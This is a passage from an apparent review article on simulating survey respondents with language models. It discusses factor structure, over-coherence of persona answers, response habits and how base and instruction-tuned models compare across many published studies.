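In decision models, spread and correlation can move in opposite directions. The analyst has to turn each set of probabilities into one answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried several ways of doing this, including rounding the average rating implied by the probabilities and, separately for each item, drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities.

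In all 14 decision models, random draws brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one but weakened the match to the human correlation pattern. For the model Jev 1.13, the similarity of the answer distributions rose from 0.77 to 0.91, while the similarity of the correlation patterns fell from 0.66 to 0.35. The probabilities were identical with and without random draws, and the independent draws only added unique variance.

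The average ratings, before rounding or sampling, show what the persona itself contributes. The largest direction accounted for 52% to 85% of their variance, depending on the model. The persona mostly set one general level for each respondent, from negative to positive, and added little that was specific to a subscale.

Rounding hides much of this. In the median decision model, the average correlation between items was 0.28, close to the human 0.22. But in 13 of the 14 models, the gap between correlations within a subscale and the other correlations was smaller than in people, which the average correlation alone doesn't show.

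### How much of an answer the persona determines

Suchecki and Florès independently explain where the correlations come from. They used 14,000 personas based on real survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona, and Suchecki and Florès measured how well the persona's attributes predicted the models' answers and those of the matched respondents.

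| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona, in units of human variance | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Share of own variance explained by the persona | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Correlation with the estimated average answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Participation ratio | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

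The persona explained 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers were closer than real people's to the typical answer for a given profile, but they were poor predictions of a particular person's answers. Suchecki and Florès call this *over-determination*.

Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough total variance, relative to people, of 0.89 for Gemini and 0.64 for GPT-5-mini. Gemini's answers varied almost as much as human answers overall, but the variation had a different source. Among people, the persona leaves about 81% of the variance unexplained. When the researchers generated answers repeatedly for the same persona, the variance between runs was only 12% of that unexplained human variance.

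On some items, a model's answers vary more across personas than people's answers do. *Plausible but Not Valid* examines one item, "I don't like changes", in detail, using 30 employees and 31 models. The employees' answers had a standard deviation of 0.83. The spread between personas was smaller than this in 29 models but not in the other two, and it was largest in Gemini 3 Flash, at 0.95.

The extra spread did not make the answers more realistic. Gemini 3 Flash's average answers correlated at −0.10 with the employees' own answers, but at −0.94 with one fact in the persona, the employee's rating of how relevant recent changes at work had been to them. The model answered as if people who found the changes irrelevant disliked change. The correlation with this rating averaged −0.72 across all 31 models, compared with −0.14 among the 263 employees. If a model's answers to many items depend on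 one persona fact in this way, factor analysis can extract that fact as a factor.

Suchecki and Florès found a similar reliance on a few attributes. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variance in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's answers. When the researchers removed the most influential attribute from the persona, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Removing the top three attributes halved the variance the persona explained.

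### Effective dimensions

The *participation ratio* in the last row of the table measures how evenly the variance is spread over independent directions:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λs are the eigenvalues. If 15 standardised items are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the ratio is 15. If all the items move together perfectly, one eigenvalue is 15, the rest are zero, and the ratio is 1. For p standardised items, the same formula can be written in terms of correlations:

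PR = p / (1 + (p − 1) × average squared correlation)

If the published ratios use standardised answers, the typical size of a correlation between two questions was about 0.20 in people's answers, 0.38 in Gemini's and 0.36 in GPT-5-mini's. The relative increase is similar to the one in the Lithuanian data, although the questions, respondents and researchers were all different.

Random noise raises the participation ratio by spreading variance over every direction, so the ratio doesn't count factors. In the earlier example of five invented populations with ten items, every population had one factor. The ratio is 4.1 for the starting population, where the items correlated at 0.40, and 9.9 for the population that consisted mostly of unique variance. A ratio of nearly ten for people therefore doesn't mean that their attitudes have ten dimensions, and the models' lower ratio may reflect less noise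 in their answers rather than fewer factors.

### Noise removed, or structure distorted?

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) give roughly this as the more favourable interpretation. They gave language models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to 20 Big Five items and had the models predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, resilience and coping. They then compared the correlations between scales in the predictions with those in the real answers.

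The correlations in Gemini 2.5's predictions followed the human ones closely but were further from zero. A line fitted to Gemini's correlations against the human ones had a slope of 1.42 and explained 92% of the variation. Every model had a slope above 1. Gemini's slope was still 1.42 when it predicted each item in a separate call, so the amplification did not come from seeing its earlier answers. This is evidence against the general explanation that models are over-coherent because they reuse earlier ratings.

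Liu and colleagues suggest that language models act as idealised participants. People misread questions, lose concentration and choose somewhat arbitrarily between "agree" and "strongly agree", and this random error weakens correlations. A model without this error would reproduce the human structure with less noise. Alpha was 0.87 in the models' answers and 0.75 in people's, as this explanation predicts. The models with the steepest slopes were also the best at predicting the participants' scores.

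Psychologists have a standard formula for how much random error weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = error-free correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

Reliability is the share of a scale's variance that isn't random error, and alpha is a common estimate of it. If two scales both have a reliability of 0.75, removing all the error would multiply their correlation by 1/0.75, or 1.33. Raising both reliabilities to 0.87 would multiply it by only 1.16. Liu and colleagues found a slope of 1.41 for correlations among the predicted scales alone, without the Big Five. Removing error can explain part of that slope but probably not all of it, although the calculation is rough because the scales differ in reliability.

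Another part may come from real differences between people that the models had no information about. Suppose half of the stable variance in both stress and resilience comes from one personality trait, and the other half is specific to each. Their error-free correlation is 0.5. A model given only the trait will produce a correlation of 1 when it predicts both scales from it. This increase involves no measurement error, and the predictions leave out true information about people. They would still look more consistent, and a model that followed the trait more closely could predict people's scores better and also have a steeper slope.

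The results from Suchecki and Florès suggest that such losses are large. If half of the variance in people's answers were random error, the persona would explain 38% of the rest, compared with roughly 70% in the models. Under the same assumption, a noise-free copy of a person would correlate at about 0.71 with that person's actual answers, but the models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26. These personas don't contain enough information for any method to reach 0.71, so the models' answers can't be those of the same people with the noise removed.

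Noise removal multiplies the correlations within subscales and those between subscales by about the same number, so the HTMT, which is the ratio of between to within, should barely change. If the within and between correlations are 0.50 and 0.30, for example, multiplying both by 1.4 gives 0.70 and 0.42, and the HTMT stays at 0.60. A stronger general factor might instead add 0.20 to both, which would give 0.70 and 0.50 and raise the HTMT to 0.71. Noise removal also shouldn't change the general factor's share of common variance, because common variance doesn't include noise.

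The Lithuanian data don't fit these predictions. Twice as many subscale pairs failed the HTMT test in the models as in people, and the general factor had a larger share in the models on all four questionnaires. The gap between within-subscale and between-subscale correlations was 0.16 in people and 0.17 in the typical language model. Noise removal strong enough to raise the average correlation from 0.22 to 0.36 should have widened the gap to about 0.26. Instead, correlations rose by similar amounts within and between subscales, as they would if a general factor had been added.

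In an extreme example, GPT-5.4 mini's answers showed a correlation of 0.75 between attitudes to change and job performance, compared with 0.37 in people. The human alphas for these questionnaires are 0.92 and 0.72, so removing all the noise from people's answers would raise their correlation only to about 0.46. The model also reversed the human ordering, in which job performance is more closely related to work engagement than to attitudes to change. Its average correlation between items was 0.23, almost exactly the human value, even though these relationships between questionnaires were wrong.

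A direct test would need people to answer the same questionnaires on several occasions. Averaging each person's answers removes much of the random error and keeps the stable differences between people. If the models only remove noise, their correlations should match the correlations in the averaged human answers better than those from a single occasion. Subscales that are distinct in the averages should also stay distinct in the models. None of these studies collected such data.

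## Base models as the source of respondents

Base models give more varied answers than tuned models, which is a reason to use them as respondents. But factor analysis also requires answers that vary together, and on personality questionnaires base models have done much worse at this than tuned ones.

### Reliability before and after tuning

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models, including six base models and a tuned version of each. Their main questionnaire has 300 items, 60 for each of the Big Five traits, and a second has 44. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

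The population consists of 1,250 rows, all from one model. Each row uses a different combination of one of 50 short self-descriptions, one of five phrases for introducing an item and one of five wordings of the answer scale. The self-descriptions are mostly about hobbies, jobs and family, and include lines such as "I live by a lake". The model rated each item separately.

The table shows four of the six pairs. The alpha column gives the range across the five traits on the main questionnaire. The other columns give average correlations between the two questionnaires, for scores on the same trait and for scores on different traits (ignoring the sign).

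| Base → tuned model | Alpha | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B → Flan-PaLM 62B | −0.55 to 0.67 → 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.05 → 0.87 | 0.29 → 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 0.03 to 0.05 → 0.76 to 0.85 | −0.01 → 0.59 | 0.02 → 0.44 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | 0.00 to 0.07 → 0.87 to 0.93 | −0.01 → 0.82 | 0.03 → 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B → Instruct | 0.03 to 0.12 → 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.28 | 0.04 → 0.20 |

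The two questionnaires agreed better after tuning for every trait in all six pairs. Mistral improved least. Serapio-García and colleagues report that its tuned version was about 2.7 times as reliable as the base version, averaged over three indices. Its average alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.39, which is still far too low to use.

These results don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because Flan-PaLM had only instruction tuning and the Llama 2 chat models had both instruction and preference tuning. But comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM does show that instruction tuning alone can make unusable scales reliable.

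The high alphas also warrant some caution because, with 60 items, an alpha of 0.93, the average for Flan-PaLM 62B, requires an average correlation of only about 0.18 between items. Tuning also strengthened the correlations between different traits, which reached 0.46 in Flan-PaLM 62B and 0.54 in Llama 2 13B Chat, although the Big Five are only weakly related in people. So part of what looks like better measurement may be the over-coherence that appeared in the Lithuanian employee survey.

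### Random answers and a possible response style

A low alpha can mean that the items have nothing in common, or that they have a lot in common but not the trait. *Guttman's lambda-6*, another reliability index in the study, helps to tell these cases apart:

λ₆ = 1 − Σe² / V

Here e² is the part of an item's variance that the other items on the scale can't predict, and V is the variance of the total score. Alpha is calculated from V and the sum of the item variances, so combining the two indices gives the share of item variance that the other items predict.

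For the base Llama 2 7B, that share is about 5% on every trait. Random numbers would explain about as much, because 59 predictors in 1,250 rows explain 59/1,249 of the variance, or 4.7%, by chance. Like the population in the last row of the earlier table of invented populations, this one has plenty of variance, but almost none of it is common. The indices can't show whether the noise came from random choices or from prompts that shifted the answers to each item in unrelated directions.

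The share was about 95% for the base PaLM 62B. Its responses to the items were very strongly correlated, yet alpha was negative for two of the five traits.

A tendency to give high or low ratings regardless of what the statement says could produce this pattern. Suppose this tendency accounts for 95% of every item's variance on a 60-item scale. If 33 items are worded in one direction and 27 in the other, most of the effect cancels out when the analyst flips the reversed items, and alpha is −0.62. With 37 and 23 items, alpha is 0.69. Differences in the balance of wording alone could therefore produce a range of alphas close to the one in the table.

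It would also explain why base PaLM's scores on the shorter questionnaire hardly varied. On a balanced scale, a row of all 2s and a row of all 4s both average 3 after the reversed items are flipped. Serapio-García and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, factor analysis of base PaLM would produce a very strong factor that reflects a response style rather than a personality trait.

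### Sensitivity to the order of the options

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* gives more evidence that base models often respond to the layout of a question instead of its content. In the study, 43 models answered 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's American Community Survey. With the options in their usual order, the entropy of a base model's answers depended more on the model's size than on the question. But the entropy of Americans' answers varies widely between questions, since they split almost evenly on sex but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year.

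All the models favoured whichever option was labelled "A", and many of the smaller ones chose it almost every time. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to evenly spread on every question.

An even spread after this averaging doesn't show that a base model gives varied answers to any one prompt. A model that always picks "A" would also have a perfectly even spread, because each answer appears in that position equally often. The bias towards "A" was about as strong in tuned models.

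How the order of the response options varies can strongly affect a factor analysis. Suppose a model picks the first of two options 80% of the time, regardless of content, and "agree" comes first in half the rows. If every item in a row uses the same order, the model agrees with 80% of the items in half the rows and 20% in the others. Any two items then correlate at 0.36, and ten of them have an alpha of 0.85. If the researcher shuffles the order separately for each item, the correlation is zero. The bias becomes a factor in the first design and unique variance in the second, both unrelated to the items' content.

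The census questions came without personas, so these results leave open how well a base model can follow one.

### Questions on which people disagree

The best evidence in favour of base models comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion polls, personality tests and moral dilemmas, and tested how well 45 models could predict the spread of answers in a group. The score is

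S = 100 × (1 − distance from people's answers / distance of an even spread from people's answers)

where distance is the total variation distance. (In practice, the lower part of the fraction is an average over the whole dataset.) A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even spread scores 0.

Most of the larger tuned models scored higher than their base versions. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, compared with 40.8 for the best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some smaller models scored lower after tuning, including the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2.

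Hu and colleagues then compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models on questions with different amounts of human disagreement, measured as entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.94) and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models did better.

Hu and colleagues also estimated how much of tuning's effect came from the loss of entropy in the answers. This loss lowered the result by 1.74 points on average, while tuning's other effects added 6.46, so tuning helped overall. They think the 6.46-point gain probably comes from following instructions better.

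A base model can do well on divisive questions without capturing much about the disagreement, though. Suppose people split 55–45 on one question and 95–5 on another. A model that always answers 50–50 is off by 0.05 on the first question and 0.45 on the second. A model that answers 80–20 in favour of the majority each time is off by 0.25 and 0.15, so it does worse on the divisive question even though it correctly identifies the more popular answer. The best base models clearly capture some information about people's answers, because their overall scores are above 0, but part of their advantage may come from spreading their answers widely.

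The tuned models' *SimBench* scores may also be biased in the other direction, exaggerating how good these models would be as a source of respondents. Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers directly from the token probabilities, but asked the tuned models to state percentages because tuned models do much better that way. Factor analysis needs a row of data for each respondent, which stated percentages don't provide. When answers are generated one respondent at a time, they can vary much less, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

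Researchers have more reason to try a base model for some questionnaires than for others. On Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies, the top five models, all of them tuned, often did worse than an even spread of answers. Because that breakdown includes no base models, it doesn't show whether they would do better.

Further training doesn't necessarily narrow a model. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments, predicted people's answers better than the base model did and kept the base model's strength on divisive questions. However, its overall score was only 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

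None of these scores involve correlations between items, so they can't show whether a model's answers would have any factors.

### Can a tuned model still adopt another view?

A population of personas depends on how much the model's answers change with the persona. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied a closely related ability, which they call *in-context steerability*. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open.

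The researchers trained Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini to favour one side. They trained all three on example answers, and also used DPO for GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning for Llama-3.1. At several points during training, they told each model to answer according to one side and then the other. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

At the start, the models were highly steerable. With more training, they chose the trained side more often by default and became harder to steer toward the other side, even on topics the training questions had not covered. Steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker.

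The models mostly didn't seem to be refusing. When Dierking and colleagues asked which of two answers expressed a given view, the models' accuracy fell at about the same rate as their steerability. In the fully trained Llama models, both had dropped to nearly zero. A little extra training on this recognition task alone raised both above 90%, and the models largely kept the preference they had learned. (The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, which may account for some of the recovery.)

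If a model loses steerability completely, all personas give the same answers and the common variance between them disappears. The experiment shows that one-sided training can cause this, but not that ordinary tuning has done so in released models. GPT-4.1 mini was still highly steerable when the experiment began, although its developer had already tuned it. The over-determination that Suchecki and Florès found also counts against a general loss of steerability, because their tuned models, if anything, followed personas too closely.

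Dierking and colleagues cite two earlier findings that come closer to comparing base and tuned models. Sorensen and colleagues found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base versions across many tasks. Goyal and colleagues found that when a prompt contradicts facts a model has memorised, the model's reliance on the prompt first rises during instruction tuning and later falls. If personas work the same way, the best source of respondents might be a lightly instruction-tuned model rather than the base model or the finished product. This is speculative, because personas don't usually contradict memorised facts.

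### Life stories instead of instructions

Base models are trained to continue documents, so telling one to "respond in a way that matches this description" may be the wrong way to give it a persona. Serapio-García and colleagues gave every model this instruction, and some of the base models' poor results may come from not following it.

Alternatively, the base model can write the personas. The researcher starts a document with an interview question about someone's life, samples a different continuation for each respondent, and puts that life story before every item. The answer then reads as a continuation of the same document. Because each story contains many details, the population could vary in more independent directions than one built from a list of six or eleven attributes.

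Longer personas have problems too. The narrators of a base model's stories won't match any particular human population unless the researcher selects them to match it. One striking detail, such as an illness, might also determine a narrator's answers to many items, just as the relevance of recent changes determined the answers to "I don't like changes".

A researcher can separate tuning's effect on the personas from its effect on the answers by having both the base and the tuned model write stories and then answer the items for every story. Comparing the two sets of stories shows whether tuning narrows the range of personas, and comparing the two models' answers for the same stories shows whether tuning changes how the model responds to them.

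### Making the comparison fair

Base and tuned models usually receive different prompts, and researchers often read their answers in different ways. Either difference can change the correlations between items, so a comparison has to account for both.

**Prompt format.** Giving the tuned model plain text instead of its chat template matches the base model's prompts, but the tuned model normally runs with the template, so it is better to test it both ways. If its correlations hardly change without the template, the template can't explain much of the gap to the base model. Worked examples, which base models often receive, should also be tested both ways, because the model may copy the ratings in them. The researcher can randomize those ratings, as long as they vary separately for each item, since a set of examples that stays fixed for a whole row can create a factor, just as a fixed order of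 options can.

Serapio-García and colleagues generally took the most probable option as the model's answer, while other studies sample an answer according to the probabilities. In the example below, half of the personas are outgoing and half are quiet, and the model answers two similar agree-or-disagree items in separate calls.

| Probability of "agree", outgoing and quiet personas | Correlation, most likely option | Correlation, sampled answers |
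|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 95% and 55% | undefined | 0.21 |

Taking the most likely option can turn a tiny difference between personas into a perfect correlation when the options have nearly equal probabilities, and can remove a large difference when the same option is most likely for every persona. Base models tend to have flatter probabilities, so the first problem will be more common in them and the second in tuned models. A fair comparison therefore requires using the same extraction method for both models, but that alone is not enough.

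With open-weight models, the researcher can avoid the choice by saving the probability of every option. As with the decision models, the average ratings calculated from these probabilities show what the personas contribute, and the spread of the probabilities shows the sampling noise. The researcher can then separate the effect of tuning on common variance from its effect on noise.

The probabilities of the options rarely add up to 1, because the model could also continue with other text. Analysts usually rescale them to add up to 1, which can hide how little probability the options received. In the Dierking experiment, the model put 91% to 95% of its probability on the two answer letters before reinforcement learning, but less than 40% in most set-ups afterwards, because the training had used full sentences as answers. A researcher should report this share for both models and, where it is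 low, score the full wording of each option instead of its letter.

Even this cannot be done with some commercial models. In the census study, OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers had to fill in the other probabilities by a rule. OpenAI also offers no base version of GPT-4o, so a matched comparison is impossible for that model.

A tuned model may decline to answer a sensitive item, while a base model may write something that isn't an answer. In a long questionnaire, even a low rate of missing answers leaves few complete rows. If 2% of the answers to each of 60 items are missing at random, only 30% of the rows are complete, and if 5% are missing, fewer than one row in 20 is complete.

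Missing answers are unlikely to be missing at random. If a tuned model refuses mainly when the persona is cruel, deleting incomplete rows removes the personas that would have varied most on cruelty. Reading the probabilities of the options avoids gaps, but for an item that the model would refuse, the result describes an answer it would rarely give. The analyst should therefore report the refusal rate for each item alongside the results. When the answers are generated text, the base and tuned models should have the same number of attempts. The analyst can then compare them on the persona–item pairs that both answered, and check whether the conclusion changes when a statistical model estimates the missing answers.

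If an item has no variance in one model's data, the analyst in a matched comparison should also drop it from both models' data and report how many such items there were. One of the tuned PaLM models gave two items the same answer in all 1,250 rows, and Serapio-García and colleagues had to drop them before calculating reliability. Dropping such items only from the tuned model's data would give that model an easier questionnaire, without the items on which its answers didn't vary.

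### The same factor model before and after tuning

Serapio-García and colleagues came closest to fitting one factor model to matched base and tuned populations. They considered factor analysis unsuitable for their data, partly because the same 50 self-descriptions recur throughout the 1,250 rows. At least two of the 50 are near-copies of others, with the sentences in a different order. Fifty descriptions can provide at most 49 independent directions of difference between personas, however many rows there are, and the questionnaire has 300 items.

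They nevertheless ran an exploratory analysis, "with great caution". The data from 13 of the 18 models passed Bartlett's test and had a KMO above 0.50. For each of these models, they extracted five factors and counted the items that loaded at least 0.30 on the factor they belong to. Only 12 of the 18 models are tuned, so at least one of the 13 is a base model.

Tuned and larger models generally matched the human factor structure better. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o had more than 72% of items on the right factor, while Llama 2 7B Chat and the tuned Mixtral had less than 45%. Even in the stronger models, some factors matched their intended traits poorly. The extraversion factor's correlation with the ordinary extraversion score was only 0.41 in GPT-4o and 0.19 in Llama 2 70B Chat.

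This analysis suggests that tuning brings the factors closer to human ones, but it is weak evidence about how tuning changes them, because each model had its own exploratory solution and nobody tested whether a base model and its tuned version could share the same loadings. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Dierking and colleagues fitted factor models, and the Lithuanian audits included no base models.

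A direct test would give the base and tuned versions of one model the same several hundred personas and the same items, with the precautions above. The analyst would fit one factor model to both populations, once with separate loadings and once with equal loadings, and measure how much worse the fit is when the loadings are equal. Because each persona appears in both populations, the analysis has to account for paired rows. The same design would work for ability tests, for which these studies don't even compare reliability before and after tuning.

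## Whether the factors come from training

When a tuned model answers a questionnaire as several hundred personas, factor analysis of the answers often yields one dominant factor. Tuning is one of four plausible causes, and several can act at once.

The factor may reflect a *real disposition or ability*. A disposition that is the same in every row adds no covariance, so it can't produce a factor by itself. But some personas might make the model more cautious than others, in its actions as well as its answers, and some prompts in an ability test might lead it to reason better on every problem. If so, factor scores should predict the model's behaviour on separate tasks under the same personas, and the factor should appear again with reverse-worded items and with a new set of personas. This explanation makes no definite prediction about the base model, because a disposition could come from any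 stage of training.

Tuning may instead have taught the model to prefer *socially desirable answers*. If this preference shifted every row equally, it would change the averages but not the covariances. But if it added one point to flattering items for half of the personas and nothing for the other half, perhaps because the other half describe unpleasant people, every pair of flattering items would gain a covariance of 0.25. The base model should show this factor weakly or not at all. Reverse-worded items should load in the expected direction, because the flattering response is to disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool". With new personas, the loadings should still follow people's ratings of how desirable each answer is.

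A *response habit*, such as favouring the high end of the scale, would raise the answers to both of those items. It could exist in the base model, the tuned model or both. It should persist if the researcher replaces the personas with irrelevant text, since any change to a prompt can strengthen or weaken a habit.

*Stereotypes learned in pretraining* could also link the items. If ordinary text tends to describe hard-working people as calm and friendly too, a persona with a demanding job may receive high ratings on all three traits. The base model should then show the same factor, if it follows the personas at all. Reverse-worded items should be answered in the opposite direction. The loadings should depend on which facts vary across the personas. For example, varying religion should give different loadings from varying occupation.

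Reverse-worded items can therefore expose a response habit, but they can't separate the other three causes from one another.

### Response habits in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured response habits in 56 instruction-tuned models. They describe an answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

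where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level and b is the respondent's habit of answering high or low. The sign k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-worded ones. For each respondent, they averaged the raw answers to the ordinary items and, separately, to the reverse-worded items. Across respondents, the covariance between these two averages is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. If noise is negligible, the habit's share of the variance is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the averages.

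For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.68 across the models and −0.82 across 20,993 people, so the habit's share was 84% in the models and 9% in people. Across all five traits, the habit's share was 81–90% in the models and 9–16% in people.

Reliability also depended on how the items were worded. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, the average correlation between items fell steeply as the share of reverse-worded items rose (r = −0.95). Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with almost no reversed items and fell below zero on some balanced ones. A dominant factor on a questionnaire worded in one direction is therefore poor evidence of a trait.

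This study compares models, so it bears only indirectly on the structure within one model. Each model answered without a persona, and the habit's share of the variance also depends on how much the respondents differ in the trait. For example, if the habit has a variance of 0.10 across models and the trait has a variance of 0.02, the habit's share is 83%. If personas raise the trait variance to 0.50 and the habit varies as before, its share falls to 17%. An analyst can run the same test within one model by treating each persona as a respondent.

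Individual models show signs of such habits. Sühr and colleagues found that models often agreed with both an item and its reverse, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Peereboom and colleagues found factors made up of reverse-scored items in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and these could have the same cause.

Meyer and colleagues doubt that post-training explains the habit. They argue that training a model to please people should make it agree too much, but some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end. This is a good argument against a general tendency to agree. It doesn't rule out tuning, because different developers' tuning could create habits in different directions, and the study included no base models. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Ansari found that tuned models avoided multiples of 10 and base models did not, but the census study found that base models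 preferred option "A" about as strongly as tuned ones did.

### A pull towards desirable answers

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five dimensions merged, with correlations of 0.92 or more. Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned versions suggested that tuning had shifted the scores towards socially desirable traits.

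Both results fit the desirability explanation, but the shift doesn't by itself explain the merger. If tuning moved every model by the same amount, the correlations among tuned models wouldn't change. Pooling base and tuned models could create a correlation, as pooling women and men added a factor in Meredith's example. Suppose half of the models are tuned and two traits are unrelated within each half. A shift of two standard deviations on both traits would produce a correlation of 0.50 in the pooled data. A correlation of 0.92 would require a shift of nearly seven standard deviations, so pooling alone is an unlikely explanation.

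The merged dimension also describes differences between models, which made up only 3% of the variance in scores. Personas within one model vary for other reasons and could have a different structure.

The same limit applies to the component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 50 models and 45 questionnaires. To interpret it, they had people rate the content of 289 of the items on six properties. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with statements about inner life and less with socially desirable ones. Both associations held after adjusting for the other rated properties, with standardised coefficients of 0.23 and −0.41. But the six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component.

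Plisiecki and colleagues hypothesize that post-training creates this dimension, because developers may train models to be agreeable but not to present themselves as human. They call for experiments on training checkpoints to test this. They also note that models from the same developer can differ widely, which complicates the explanation. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. The highest score was 8.05.

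Much of this component might disappear in a persona population. The models differed less on some items when prompted to give a typical human's answers, and a score based on those items correlated at 0.86 with the component. A model given a persona also answers as a human, so differences in what a model claims about its own inner life should matter less.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a broad "good assistant" factor on a questionnaire written for language models. That factor and four others were almost unchanged when the researchers averaged each model's repeated runs, so sampling noise didn't create them. But this study also compares different models, and a factor that resembles the goal of tuning doesn't necessarily come from tuning.

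Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* describes a study in which models shifted further towards desirable Big Five answers when given five or more questions than when given only a few. Asking all the items in one call could therefore produce a stronger desirability factor than asking them in separate calls.

### Do the answers match behaviour?

If a factor reflects a real disposition, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. The 25-model study measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with scenarios. The two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07.

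*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models have more stable and coherent trait profiles, but finds a dissociation between their self-reports and behaviour. Tuning can evidently make a model's answers more coherent without making them describe its behaviour more accurately.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares base and tuned versions of models under matched conditions, using plain prompts and both orders of the answer options. Tuning changed the models' value profiles in a consistent way on a second measure of values, but this did not consistently match the change in questionnaire scores.

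These results make it less likely that a questionnaire factor is a disposition, although none comes from a test of a factor within one model. Such a test would require checking whether personas with high factor scores also make the model behave differently.

### Structure that exists before tuning

Exaggerated links between traits also appear in language models without preference tuning. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) examines how 18 earlier models of this kind, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, associate words for personality traits. The correlations between words mostly had the same direction as in people's ratings from a 1996 survey but were much larger. The study shows that a model can learn overly strong links between traits from ordinary text. Because it analyses single words rather than questionnaires, it does not show how much those links affect a model's answers under a persona.

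To find the main differences between roles inside individual models, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three tuned models play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and recorded the average internal activations for each role. In each model, the direction of greatest variation ran from fantastical characters to roles that resemble a helpful assistant.

Lu and colleagues found nearly identical directions in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B. They conclude that the directions probably come from pretraining, although they look like a product of tuning. The evidence is only suggestive because the base model processed role-play text written by the tuned version instead of playing the roles itself, and some of the similarity may come from that text. The analysis also concerns activations, which may not have the same structure as questionnaire answers.

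The closest published comparison of questionnaire answers from base and tuned models comes from Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires on topics such as empathy, personality and loneliness. The prompt contained one student's answers to one questionnaire, and the model filled in the other six as that student, one item per call. Base and tuned versions received identical prompts without a chat template.

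The table shows two of the seven pairs of models. A slope of 1 means that, on average, the relationships between questionnaires are as strong as in the students' own answers, and a higher slope means they are exaggerated.

| Model | Slope in answers, base → tuned | Slope from internal activations, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 → 1.35 | 1.63 → 1.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.28 → 1.53 | 1.70 → 1.77 |

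About half of the exaggeration in the tuned Qwen model's answers was present before tuning, while all of Llama's appeared afterwards. Tuning therefore seems to strengthen the relationships between questionnaires, but it doesn't always create the exaggeration. Measurement error in the students' answers doesn't explain all of it either. After a correction for that error, the models with at least 7 billion parameters still had slopes of 1.19 to 1.39.

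For the last column, Hsu and colleagues used regression to predict questionnaire answers from the model's activations. The slopes barely differ between base and tuned versions, which suggests that the base models already contain much of the information behind the correlations. However, a test on synthetic data showed that the method itself inflates slopes. Another internal measure, which compared the activation directions for 16 subscales with the human correlations, separated base and tuned models sharply. The match reached 0.66 in the tuned Qwen 14B but was at most 0.14 in any base model.

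### Why similar tuned models prove little

Finding the same factor in many tuned models doesn't show that tuning caused it, because the comparison includes no untuned models. The factor could also come from overlap in the models' pretraining text or from the items, which are the same for every model. For example, answers to "I worry about things" and "I get stressed easily" should correlate in any model that follows the meaning of the two statements.

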